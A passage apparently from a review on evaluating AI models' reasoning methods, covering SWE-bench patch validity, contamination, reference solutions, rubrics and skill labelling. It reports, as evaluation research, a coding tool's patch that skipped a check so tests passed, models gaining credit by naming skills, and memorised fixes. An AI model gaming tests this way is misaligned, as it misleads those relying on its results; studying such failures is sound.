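One of their examples comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point with real coordinates caused an error because SymPy misidentified them as imaginary. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. A tool called CodeStory instead wrote a patch that skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This allowed real coordinates but also imaginary ones, which the benchmark's tests did not cover.

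Other teams have found similar problems by adding tests. *UTBoost* (2025) rechecked 584 passing patches from SWE-bench Verified and found 92 wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that test suites built this way rejected 19.71% of previously passing patches and lowered the top score from 78.80% to 62.20%. The rates differ partly because the teams checked different patches with different tests, so none is a general error rate for SWE-bench.

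Adding tests doesn't always work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) identified 484 wrong patches that had passed the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents. Its new tests caught 264 of them. The researchers wanted to check that each new test accepted correct patches other than the reference, but for many tasks they had no such patches.

Tests can also reject correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) examines false acceptance and false rejection separately, which is sensible because stricter tests can reduce false acceptance but increase false rejection.

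A project may not want a patch even if it works. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI patches and 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted, without telling them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

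Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, which tests of a program's output don't measure. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may differ for current models.

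### Right behaviour by any method

Even a test suite that covered every possible input couldn't distinguish `by_gcd` from `by_search`, and the same is true of programs that models have written. Chen and colleagues print eight of Codex's attempts at a function that decides whether a number is prime. One correct attempt tries dividing by 2 and then by the odd numbers up to the square root, while another tries every number from 2 to n − 1. For 13,441, one of the problem's examples, the first needs 58 divisions and the second needs 13,439, but pass@k counts each as one success. A formal proof of correctness wouldn't distinguish them either, since a formally verified program can still use the wrong algorithm.

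*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes protocol validity as the condition that a model must need the intended capability to succeed. Pass@k can serve as evidence of a model's method only when this condition holds, and memorization can violate it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or solutions in training. A model that remembers the developers' fix can submit a correct patch without having found the bug.

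A model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its program either. *Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which write out their reasoning before the code. Each model attempted 230 Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark and 111 new-feature tasks from SWE-bench, which gave 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code in total.

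| | Code passed | Code failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged correct | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Reasoning judged flawed | 25 | 757 | 782 |
| Total | 210 | 813 | 1,023 |

Of the 210 programs that passed, 25 (11.9%) came with flawed reasoning. The paper reports that 18.5% of the programs with correct reasoning failed, but the counts in its table give 56 out of 241, or 23%. Since those counts add up correctly, 23% looks like the better figure.

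The annotators defined "flawed" broadly, to include reasoning that contradicted the request, missed boundary cases or error handling, put steps in an unreasonable order, or included redundant steps. They also counted problems that stemmed from an unclear or incomplete request. One task, for example, was to write a function that removes a trailing path separator (the slash between folder names), with no instructions for what to do if there were two. The model's plan was to remove both, but the tests required removing only one, and the annotators attributed the failure to the unclear request.

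The 11.9% is also an average of very different rates. Of the 25 cases, 18 came from Gemini's 62 passing programs, 7 from o1's 71, and none from DeepSeek-R1's 77. When the annotators analysed the failed programs, they could see the test results and error messages, which may have made them readier to find fault with the reasoning. The link between flawed reasoning and failing code is therefore probably somewhat weaker than the table suggests. The labels also record only whether the reasoning was good, not whether it followed the intended method.

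In earlier work on mathematics, higher accuracy did not always come with better steps. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained a model called ReasonEval to estimate the probability that each step of a solution is valid. A solution gets the score of its weakest step. They applied ReasonEval to models specialised in mathematics, using 100 solutions per problem from the MATH benchmark. WizardMath-7B-V1.1 got 31.0% of answers right, against 18.7% for the larger WizardMath-70B, but ReasonEval flagged a wrong step in almost the same share of their right answers (16.7% and 16.5% respectively).

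These shares depend on the cut-off score below which a solution counts as having a wrong step. Xia and colleagues chose that cut-off partly by having people check solutions from two other models, so the close agreement between its results and those people's judgments (29.8% against 29.2% for one model, 31.3% against 28.3% for the other) isn't independent confirmation. The more accurate model may also have solved harder problems, where wrong steps are more likely.

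It is fairer to compare how often each model produced a right answer with no detected wrong step. About 26% of the first model's solutions met both conditions, compared with about 16% of the second's. The first model, which was more accurate, produced more of these solutions, but its right answers were no more likely to have sound steps.

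## Writing down the intended method

To check whether a solution with sound steps also used the intended method, an evaluator has to write that method down and compare the model's steps with it. This takes several decisions, even for the card and envelope question.

### Is the method required?

An evaluator should first decide whether the model must use a particular method or only has to argue soundly. Many grading instructions require only a sound argument. Under the rubric (list of marking criteria) in *PAPO* (2026), a mathematical solution scores 1 if it is completely correct and clearly set out, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has fatal errors. The rubric doesn't specify a method, so `by_search` could score 1 with its 340 true statements.

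*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 106 theoretical physics problems, also usually accepts any valid derivation. But one problem requires finding the paths of light rays in a slightly deformed geometry by two routes, first by factorising an expression and then by solving a quadratic equation approximately. DeepSeek v4 Pro did the factorisation, wrote down the quadratic and then stated, without solving it, that it gives the same result. It got no credit for that part because the question required both routes.

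It is fairest to state a required method in the question. A model that searches for the answer when told to "use the greatest common divisor" has not followed the instruction. Without that instruction, a search shows which method the model chose, but it doesn't show that the model can't find a gcd.

### Essential, optional and forbidden steps

Whether a step is essential can depend on the rest of the solution. *Choose Your Own Solution* (Oakeson, Winder et al., 2025) shows this with exercises in which students build a program or proof by putting ready-made lines in order. One exercise asks for a function that adds two numbers and provides six lines, which can form four correct programs. A student can set `sum = 0` and then add each number to it, or write `sum = first + second`. The line `sum = 0` is essential in the first solution and harmless but unnecessary in the second.

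Teachers often include wrong lines, called distractors, in these exercises. Oakeson and colleagues point out that once a student has chosen a route, correct lines that belong only to other routes also act as distractors.

A reference should distinguish errors from valid methods that the evaluator forbids, because they need different verdicts. "20 is prime" is an error in any solution, whereas trying 1, 2, 3 and so on is a valid method that an evaluator forbids only because it bypasses the ability being tested.

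### The size and order of steps

Some steps contain too much for a single verdict. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) examines a step stating that a song was neither classical music that Max listens to nor from the 12th century. The premises supported the first claim but not the second. If the writer had split this step in two, a grader could have accepted the first and rejected the second.

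Steps can also be too small. Suppose a model is asked for the lcm of 20 and 17 and writes: "The gcd is 1, and the lcm is the product divided by the gcd. 20 × 17 = 340, so the answer is 340." If the reference lists the four divisions of Euclid's algorithm, the rule for the lcm, the product and the answer, it has seven steps, and the solution contains three of them (43%). If the reference replaces the four divisions with "the gcd is 1", it has four steps, and the solution contains them all. The longer reference is right for testing Euclid's algorithm, but if the evaluator only wants to see the rule applied, the shorter one is better.

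*RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, divides a reference solution into its main ideas and then into substeps. An evaluator who does the same can base the score on the main ideas and use the substeps to locate mistakes.

The reference should also specify how much explanation a step needs. In *PHYSELITE*, a benchmark of 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a problem in which two balls of different temperatures are brought into contact. A model used the standard entropy-change formula and got the right result. A human expert gave the step full marks, but GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, gave it half marks because the model hadn't explained the reversible process behind the formula. A note in the reference that solvers may use the formula without deriving it would have prevented the disagreement.

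The order of steps usually matters less than it seems to. In the card and envelope problem, the solver can find either the gcd or the product first, as long as both come before the division. An earlier version of the exercises that Oakeson and colleagues extended therefore records which steps each step depends on. It accepts any order in which every step comes after the ones it needs, and gives more partial credit the fewer changes a student's answer needs to become correct. A strict order is appropriate when the exercise tests the order itself, as in a safety procedure.

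### Five formats

These decisions largely determine the format.

| Format | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list of steps | The order is part of the method | Marks down harmless reordering |
| Unordered set of steps | Only the presence of each step matters | Can't detect a conclusion that comes before its reasons |
| Dependency graph | Several orders are valid, and the evaluator wants to see where an argument breaks | Takes the most work, and a missing link is easy to overlook |
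| List of sub-skills | The evaluator wants to compare many problems that need the same abilities | Doesn't show whether the solver applied them correctly |
| Scoring rubric | Some steps deserve more credit, or solutions vary too much to list | Relies on the grader's judgment |

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) uses ordered lists of reference steps in StepSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science problems with images. Its program compares a model's written steps with the reference in sequence and can't go back to an earlier step. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark*, treat the reference as a set, so a reference step counts if any sentence in the model's answer matches it, wherever that sentence appears.

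Combining formats doesn't always help. *RefGrader* tried combining criteria tied to the steps of a particular reference solution with milestones that needn't belong to any one solution. This hybrid did worse than the other versions with the same number of stages, probably because the two kinds of criteria weren't fully compatible.

### The card and envelope reference in two formats

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a model can solve the problem with Euclid's algorithm. As a dependency graph, the reference could look like this:

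| Step | Content | Depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The answer is the least common multiple of 20 and 17 | – | essential |
| B | Euclid's algorithm leaves remainders 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the gcd is 1 | – | essential |
| C | lcm(a, b) = a × b / gcd(a, b) | – | essential |
| D | 20 × 17 = 340 | – | essential |
| E | Dividing 340 by the gcd gives 340 | A, B, C, D | essential |
| F | Check: 340 is 17 packs of cards and 20 packs of envelopes | E | optional |
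| X | Trying numbers one after another | – | forbidden |

Steps A to D don't depend on each other, so the graph accepts them in any of 4! = 24 orders, while an ordered list would accept only one.

A rubric for the same purpose could award five points:

| Points | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises that the answer is the least common multiple |
| 2 | Finds the gcd by a method that works for any pack sizes (1 point for showing or stating in another way that there is no common factor) |
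| 1 | Divides the product by the gcd, or multiplies because the gcd is 1 |
| 1 | Answers 340 |

The rubric is shorter, gives extra weight to the ability under test and can include a condition such as "works for any pack sizes". The graph is better at showing which step is missing and what depended on it.

### A correct solution by another route

The reference sentence for BLEU and ROUGE was "17 is prime and does not divide 20 so the lcm is 340". Its reasoning is sound, and arguably neater than Euclid's algorithm, but it contains only step A of the five essential steps in the graph. It therefore scores 1 out of 5, the same as a search that starts by naming the least common multiple. Under the rubric, the search gets 2 points and the sentence gets 3 or 4, depending on whether the grader thinks the sentence implies the multiplication.

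The main objection to comparing solutions with a reference is that it can penalise reasoning that is unconventional but sound. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) raises this objection about marking against model solutions in engineering courses, and recommends rubrics based on explicit criteria instead. This helps only if the criteria don't prescribe a method, and the second criterion above deliberately prescribes one.

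How serious the objection is depends on what the evaluator concludes from the score. It is fair to say that the sentence about primes does not use Euclid's algorithm, but wrong to call it a poor solution. Readers of a benchmark are likely to take a low score to mean that a solution is poor, so evaluators have looked for ways to give credit for other methods.

**Several references.** The evaluator can write a reference for each known route and count the best match. For each question in their benchmark, which involves reasoning about several images, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write three solution paths, which people then corrected. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the paths, the score is

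process score = max over i of (steps of Rᵢ found in the model's answer / steps in Rᵢ)

The paper calls this share precision, but the share of reference steps found is normally called recall. The score takes the maximum over whole paths, so a model can't gain credit by combining half of one route with half of another.

Different reference paths for the same question may use the same method. The dataset's 68,882 steps work out at about three paths of 4.83 steps for each of its 4,750 questions, but the paper counts an average of 1.93 distinct solutions. For StepSTEM, experts kept an alternative only if it differed substantially from the first solution, and found a second for 72 of the 283 problems and a third for 14. In mathematics, only one problem in 30 has a second solution. A model that solves one of the other mathematics problems by an unlisted route still loses credit.

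Extra references also make scores harder to compare. Each one gives a solution another chance to match, perhaps by accident, so it is easier to score well on a question with three references than on a question with one. If the aim is to detect the intended method, a match with a reference that uses another method shouldn't count, so the evaluator needs to record which reference matched as well as how closely.

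**Equivalence rules.** The evaluator can allow alternatives for individual steps instead of writing out whole solutions. For step B, the evaluator could accept Euclid's algorithm, a comparison of prime factors, or the remark that 17 is prime and doesn't divide 20. Oakeson and colleagues let teachers write such alternatives with an "or" sign. Their program uses these to generate every complete version of the graph, then grades the student against the closest one.

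None of the 12 exercises listed needed more than eight versions, although ten steps with two alternatives each could give 2^10 = 1,024. Deciding what counts as equivalent is harder. The wider version of step B is fair if the evaluator wants to know whether the model understands common factors, but not if the evaluator is testing Euclid's algorithm, because the wider version doesn't require the model to use it.

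Zhang and colleagues apply equivalence more loosely in *PHYRD*, where graders accept different notation, equivalent expressions and other valid derivations. One question asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N", which could mean derivatives with respect to N or to log N. The graders accepted either reading if the answer stated which one it used and kept to it. Under this rule, graders don't need a full list of alternatives in advance, but they must be able to recognise a valid one.

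**Grading the model's own derivation.** Xu and colleagues grade the steps in the model's answer without matching them to the reference, because physics problems often have several valid solutions. Three language models separately divide the answer into key steps and give each step 1, 0.5 or 0, and the process score is the average. On 800 answers that human experts also graded, this score differed from the human score by between 0.06 (in mechanics) and 0.13 (in optics) on a scale from 0 to 1.

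This treats an unusual solution fairly and gives information that the final answer doesn't. Grok-4.2 got more answers right than Claude Opus 4.6 (33.7% to 28.1%), but Claude's process score was slightly higher (49.6 to 47.6).

Without a reference, the score shows only whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it follows the intended method. The score is also the fraction of the model's own steps that are correct, so it depends on how finely the model divides its work. One false step out of two gives 0.5, but if the model splits the correct part into nine small steps, the same mistake gives 0.9. Judges can limit this effect by grouping minor steps, but they then have to decide how large a step is, which a reference would have fixed beforehand.

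*PHYRD* gives credit for a part of a problem only if the answer contains every conclusion, derivation and condition that the question requires. There is no partial credit within a part, so a model can't raise its score by splitting steps. Any route is allowed, and the method counts only where the question asks for it, as in the problem about light rays.

An evaluator can also combine the approaches. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) uses a fixed rubric, which checks for the required steps of standard solutions, and a flexible one for other valid routes, then gives the student the higher of the two marks. This is sensible for grading, but someone studying methods should keep both marks, because a high flexible mark with a low fixed one suggests a sound solution by another route, which the higher mark alone wouldn't show.

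### When the reference is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reference is correct. Ansari and Liza tested this assumption on P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems with human-written solutions. Each step of a solution names the premises or earlier steps that support it, so one can check whether the step follows from them.

In one problem, the premises are that the monitor LG34 is in the lab and that all monitors in the lab cost less than their original price. One step uses these premises to conclude that LG34 costs less than its original price. Ansari and Liza had a language model, o3-mini, translate each step into formal logic. They then used a program called Z3 to look for a case where the cited premises were true and the conclusion false. If no such case exists, the premises entail the conclusion.

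They applied this to 386 solutions with 1,514 steps. Some steps had no usable translation or referred to a step missing from the dataset, which left 1,305 for Z3 to check.

| Result | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the support it cites | 1,075 |
| Follows from the problem's full set of premises, but not from the support it cites | 191 |
| Follows from neither: human reasoning error | 21 |
| Follows from neither: error in translating the step into logic | 11 |
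| Follows from neither: error in the dataset's own logical version of the problem | 7 |

In total, 230 steps (17.6%) failed the first check. Only 202 of the 386 solutions (52.3%) passed as a whole, meaning that every step had a translation that followed from its cited support and the solution reached the required conclusion.

Nearly half of the solutions failed the check, but not always because people reasoned badly. The 21 confirmed reasoning errors are 1.6% of the checked steps. One of them is the song example, whose writer knew that three statements were not all true and concluded that a particular one was false. Most of the other failures were incomplete citations. For example, one step concluded that some German politician had sat in both the Prussian parliament and the Reichstag, but it cited only the premise about the man's seats and left out the premise that he was a German politician.

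An incomplete citation does no harm in a list or set of steps, because the statement is still true and a model that makes it should get credit. In a dependency graph, however, it leaves out a link, and nearly 15% of the steps (191 of 1,305) have incomplete citations. A grader using that graph would accept a solution that reached the conclusion without establishing that the man was German.

The check itself makes errors. Ansari and Liza read 50 of the steps that had passed and found that o3-mini had translated 46 of them faithfully. They had also excluded 354 problems beforehand because the dataset's logical version of the premises did not support the dataset's answer, so the 386 solutions come only from the better formalized problems.

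By contrast, Xu and colleagues found no errors in the steps when they audited 800 of their reference solutions. People rechecked the steps for gaps and inconsistencies, without a logic solver. The solutions also don't name the support for each step, and most of the failures in P-FOLIO arose in that support. A person who reads a solution with the whole problem in mind can easily supply a missing premise without noticing.

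The reference itself therefore needs checking before anyone uses it to score a model. If the steps are formal enough, an automated solver can check each one against its stated support. Otherwise, someone who didn't write the reference can check each step by hand, using only the support it cites. Zhang and colleagues also have someone try to answer the question without seeing anything else, and reviewers compare the result with the reference. A disagreement may come from a mistake in that attempt, an ambiguous question or a faulty reference.

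The audit continues during scoring. If a model's answer contradicts the reference in *PHYRD*, the graders check both against the question before marking the model wrong, and they apply any correction to all the models. Otherwise, a model could lose credit for a correct answer because of an error in the reference.

### References written by a model

Writing references by hand is slow, so evaluators often have a language model draft them. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o draft the steps from each question, its images and the correct answer, and 17 students and graduates checked the drafts. They had to correct at least one step in 1,198 of the 4,750 questions (about 25%), which would otherwise have had faulty references.

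The checkers also found that 355 of the answers taken from older datasets were wrong. GPT-4o had been given these answers as correct and told to write three ways of reaching each one. Giving a model the answer helps it on most questions, but giving it a wrong answer amounts to asking for a plausible argument for a false conclusion.

Human correction may not catch every problem. The work took about 200 hours. If that is the total for all 17 people, they had two and a half minutes per question to check three solution paths and an average of six images. People who start from a finished draft may also tend to accept its method rather than look for a better one.

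Errors that the reference shares with the tested model are especially hard to detect because, unlike other reference errors, they don't produce a disagreement that someone can investigate. Suppose the model that writes the reference lists both 17 and 20 as prime, and the tested model does too. The false step matches the reference and gets credit, while a model that correctly lists only 17 loses some. Using a different company's model to write the reference reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since models trained on similar text may well make the same errors.

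StepSTEM gave the language model a smaller role. Experts verified the solutions, and GPT-5.4 Codex only divided them into steps and labelled each step as text or image. People then reviewed the result. Language models also suggested alternative strategies, and the experts kept the ones they verified as correct and substantially different. The experts spend some time rejecting bad suggestions this way, but they also gain valid routes that they might have missed.

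## Comparing the sub-skills a solution uses

A reference made of steps such as "20 × 17 = 340" fits only one question. To compare methods across hundreds of questions, an evaluator needs units that recur, such as checking whether two numbers share a factor. Labelling each solution with the sub-skills it uses gives sets that are easy to compare. The practice comes from education research, where people usually labelled the questions rather than the answers. Work on language models has kept that habit, which matters a great deal when the aim is to find out which method a model used.

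### Knowledge components and the Q-matrix

Tutoring software has to decide what a student should practise next, so it needs a list of things a student can learn. LearnLab's *Knowledge component* defines a knowledge component as a mental structure or process that a learner uses to accomplish steps in a task. The term covers facts, principles, skills and even misconceptions, so "the least common multiple is always the product" could be a knowledge component. In the tutors that *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* describes, each component corresponds roughly to the knowledge needed for one step, and the software keeps estimating which components a student has mastered.

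A Q-matrix links questions to skills. It has a 1 wherever the author thinks a question needs a skill, and a 0 elsewhere:

| Question | Translate the wording | Find common factors | Compute a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest equal number of cards (packs of 20) and envelopes (packs of 17) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplify 34/51 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| How many cards are in 17 packs of 20? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A student who gets only the last question right probably can't find common factors, because both of the other questions need that skill. Tatsuoka's rule-space model, an early statistical method of this kind, sorts people into patterns of mastered skills according to which questions they got right. Its fundamental assumption is that specific skills can describe each question, as Gierl, Leighton and Hunka write in *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis*.

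The assumption causes problems when a question can be solved in several ways. A student who tries 20, 40, 60 and so on until a number fits will get the card question right, and the answer will count in the matrix as evidence of finding common factors. *Evaluation of the q matrix Method* is more relevant to judging methods, because it uses the technique to identify which strategies students used in proofs.

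Education researchers can also test whether a proposed component behaves like a skill by checking whether students make fewer errors on it as they practise. In *Identifying and Evaluating Novel Knowledge Component Models for Programming Skills*, Demirtaş ran this test on seven semesters of exercises from an introductory programming course. Error rates fell fairly consistently for control structures such as "if" and "for", but less so for operators, which can appear almost anywhere in a program. Among larger patterns, "counting" behaved like a skill, but "multiway branching", which describes only a common structure, did not.

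A language model doesn't normally learn from question to question during a test, so its evaluator can't use this check. The nearest equivalent is to see whether the model's accuracy on questions with a given label predicts its accuracy on new questions with that label.

### From written solutions to labels

Labelling the skills in a solution requires a list of skills, a label for each step, a way to merge near-duplicates and a check on the result. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) drew the list from the solutions themselves. They had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which include images, using one skill per step. GPT-4o named each skill at several levels of detail, from "visual recognition" down to "treble clef recognition". The broader names cover more questions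 but are less informative.

GPT-4o named about ten skills per question when it wrote out a solution first, compared with about six when it only listed the relevant skills. Writing solutions first produced 690,000 labels in total, 128,000 of them distinct. The researchers merged labels whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation". This left 332 skills with at least 100 questions each.

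Three other models checked GPT-4o's labels. They were given the labels for each question, mixed with an equal number of unrelated ones, and asked which were relevant. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels. In a smaller check of 640 labels by people, the figure was 95.7%. The acceptance rate was about the same for questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, so a model may be able to name the skills a question requires even when it can't solve it.

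GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within 0.4% of each other overall, but the labels showed larger differences on particular skills. Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two on questions that involved computing molar mass, and 19% less accurate on those that involved applying constitutional law. Using the labels to send each question to the model that had done best on other questions with the same skills raised accuracy by about 3%.

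### Skills a question needs and skills an answer uses

All these labels describe what a question needs, judging by GPT-4o's solution, rather than how Gemini or Claude answered it. Moayeri and colleagues say they use the solutions to annotate data, not to analyse the model that wrote them. They also told the tested models to be concise and, on multiple-choice questions, to give only the letter, which left many answers with no working to label.

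A high score for "computing molar mass" therefore means that a model did well on questions where GPT-4o computed a molar mass. The model may have computed it too, or it may have eliminated implausible options. An evaluator who wants to know which method the model used has to label the model's own solution.

The relevance check doesn't help with this, because the unrelated labels were chosen to be unlike the real ones. For the card question, a checker could reasonably accept both "find common factors" and "test divisibility", since either can lead to the answer. A check on an answer's labels should instead mix in skills from a different method for the same question and ask which ones the answer used. It also helps if the labeller has to quote the words that support each label, because a language model may otherwise list the skills it would have used itself.

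Demirtaş had the same problem with students. More than 300 exercises had labels for the programming patterns they required, and Demirtaş treated every submission as an attempt at those patterns. Demirtaş found that labelling only the exercises made it hard to collect accurate data on some patterns, and recommended detecting patterns automatically in the submissions.

### Scoring the overlap

Let R be the set of skills in the reference and S the set in the model's solution. Then

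skill recall = |R ∩ S| / |R|

skill precision = |R ∩ S| / |S|

Jaccard overlap = |R ∩ S| / |R ∪ S|

Here |R ∩ S| is the number of skills in both sets, and |R ∪ S| is the number in at least one. Jaccard overlap falls when the solution lacks a reference skill or uses an extra one.

For the card question, the reference set of sub-skills could be {translate the wording, see that 20 and 17 share no factor, compute the multiple}. A solution by search uses {translate the wording, list candidates, test divisibility}. The two sets share one skill out of five, so recall and precision are both 1/3 and the Jaccard overlap is 1/5, although both solutions are right.

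| Solution | Answer | Recall | Precision | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through candidates | right | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| "We need the least common multiple, which is 340" | right | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| "17 is prime and does not divide 20 so the lcm is 340" | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "They share no factor, so the lcm is 20 × 17 = 360" | wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third solution scored only 1 out of 5 against the reference graph for Euclid's algorithm. It matches fully here because the sub-skill covers any way of seeing that the numbers share no factor. (The table assumes that the labeller counts the unexplained 340 in this solution as computing the multiple. If not, recall and Jaccard overlap are both 2/3.)

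The other rows show two weaknesses of comparing skills. An answer with almost no working gets a higher Jaccard overlap than a complete search, because it has fewer skills that differ from the reference. A solution can also use exactly the same skills as the reference and get the multiplication wrong, so the answer and the steps still need separate checks.

The search also gets credit only for translating the wording, which nearly every solution to a word problem must do. One remedy is to give common skills less weight. When Moayeri and colleagues chose a model for each question, they weighted each skill by 1 divided by the number of questions that involve it. Suppose translation occurs in 1,000 questions and each of the other four skills in 50. The weighted Jaccard overlap is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 4 × 0.02), or about 0.01 instead of 0.2.

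### Vague labels and different labellers

The scores depend heavily on how specific the skill labels are. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to divide questions into sub-tasks and sort them by skill, using skill lists of different lengths. One question gives the hours when Brandon and Levi are free and asks how many half-hour meetings are possible.

| Sub-task | List of 5 skills | List of 10 skills | List of 20 skills |
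|---|---|---|---|
| Find when both are free | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slots | Overlap of time intervals |
| Find the possible slots | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slots | Counting slots |
| Count them | Duration arithmetic | Scheduling slots | Counting slots |
| Format the answer as JSON (a data format) | JSON reporting | Scheduling slots | JSON output |

With the list of ten skills, every sub-task gets the same label, including the formatting, so any two solutions labelled this way would have a Jaccard overlap of 1. A longer list helps only up to a point. The researchers preferred 20 skills to 40 for these questions, partly because some of the longer lists contained near-duplicates. Two names for one skill make solutions look more different than they are.

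A skill label can also specify a method. One of the skills for the hardest problems is "GCD/LCM via prime factorization". A solution that uses Euclid's algorithm would have to get that label, which would be wrong, or "other", which would hide that it also finds a GCD.

The scores also depend on which labels are merged. If a program treats "test divisibility" as the same skill as "see that 20 and 17 share no factor", the search's recall and precision double to 2/3 and its Jaccard overlap rises from 1/5 to 1/2. Moayeri and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95 to merge labels but only 0.85 to count two labellers as agreeing. Even at 0.85, different models agreed somewhat less when they listed skills themselves than when they judged a given list, where agreement was above 0.9. The researchers think their lists may be incomplete, and say that one can nearly always divide a skill further.

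Two people or models may label the same solution differently, so it is worth having them label it independently and computing the overlap between their labels. If that overlap is only 0.6, an overlap of 0.6 between a solution and the reference is not evidence that the solution used a different method.

### Asking for skills by name

An evaluator can ask a model to use specific skills instead of inferring them from its answer. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) does this with 101 language skills, such as metaphor and particular forms of argument, and 100 topics. For each test, the evaluator picks k skills and a topic at random and asks for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that shows all the skills. A grading model awards one point for each skill shown and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit.

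In one example, the topic was sewing and the skills were metaphor, red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts the reader) and modus ponens ("if P then Q; P; therefore Q"). The model wrote that if needles were keys to crafting melodies, each perfect stitch would be a note, and then changed the subject to birdsong. The grader gave points for the metaphor and the red herring but none for modus ponens. The text has an if-then statement, but it never asserts the condition or draws the conclusion.

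The share of tests with full marks, as graded by GPT-4, fell as the number of skills rose:

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested |

These models are now old. Each figure also counts the best of three attempts, so, like pass@3, it overstates what a user would get from a single attempt. The design is still useful because random combinations of skills are hard to memorise. With 101 skills, there are more than four million ways to choose four, before choosing a topic.

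Models sometimes earned points for a skill by naming it in their text. When Yu and colleagues gave no credit for skills named this way, GPT-4's share of full marks on five skills dropped from 36% to 24%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on three skills dropped from 20% to 10%. A labeller who sees "using the Euclidean algorithm" in a solution may likewise tick the skill without checking for the divisions.

The choice of grader made an even larger difference. On three skills, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat never got full marks from GPT-4 but got them 33% of the time from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The latter gave higher grades in general, especially to models in its own family. Human graders weren't a reliable standard either. Five researchers who graded a small sample differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

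Skill-Mix tests whether a model can display a skill on request, but not whether it would use that skill on a problem that doesn't mention it.

### Supplying the answers to sub-tasks

Another way to test a model is to help it with part of a problem and see whether it can do the rest. An and colleagues use a "teacher" model to divide a question into sub-tasks and solve each one. If the tested model fails the original question, it gets versions that include the answer to the first sub-task, then the first two, and so on up to all but the last. They call the smallest number of supplied answers that leads to success k.

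In one example from An and colleagues, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. Suppose a model fails to work out her earnings, fails again when told that she uses seven eggs, but succeeds when also told that nine are left. Then k is 2, and they conclude that the model can multiply but can't combine the subtraction with the multiplication.

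The help is cumulative, so it doesn't isolate one sub-task. The model in the example might have succeeded when told only about the nine eggs, or it might have needed both facts. Giving it the second answer without the first would show which. An and colleagues wanted to study how skills interact, so they accept that their design makes it harder to attribute a failure to a single skill.

They tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and calculations with dates and times. On the date and time questions, Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B had nearly the same accuracy (31.8% and 32.5%). But on the 65 questions that required finding overlapping free time and counting meeting slots, Qwen2.5-3B failed 23% even when given every answer but the last, compared with 8% for Granite-3.3-8B. On 61 questions that combined unit conversion with arithmetic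 on durations, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% unaided and the rest with help, while Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% unaided and still failed 59% when given every answer but the last.

The researchers also checked whether rewording the question could explain the gains. They took questions that three of the models had solved only with help and replaced the supplied answers with placeholders. The models then solved between 7.6% and 14.4% of these questions. Most of the gain therefore came from the supplied answers, though rewording alone seems to have been enough for about one question in eight. The check can't show that a model lacked the skill for the supplied step, because a shorter problem also leaves fewer chances for a mistake.

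The experiment follows the teacher's method, even when the tested model used a different one. If a model attempted the card question by search and lost count, it would get help with common factors, and its success would look like evidence of a gap in that skill. When a second teacher divided the time questions, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common sticking points stayed the same. That is reasonable agreement for a general profile of a model but weak support for diagnosing one answer.

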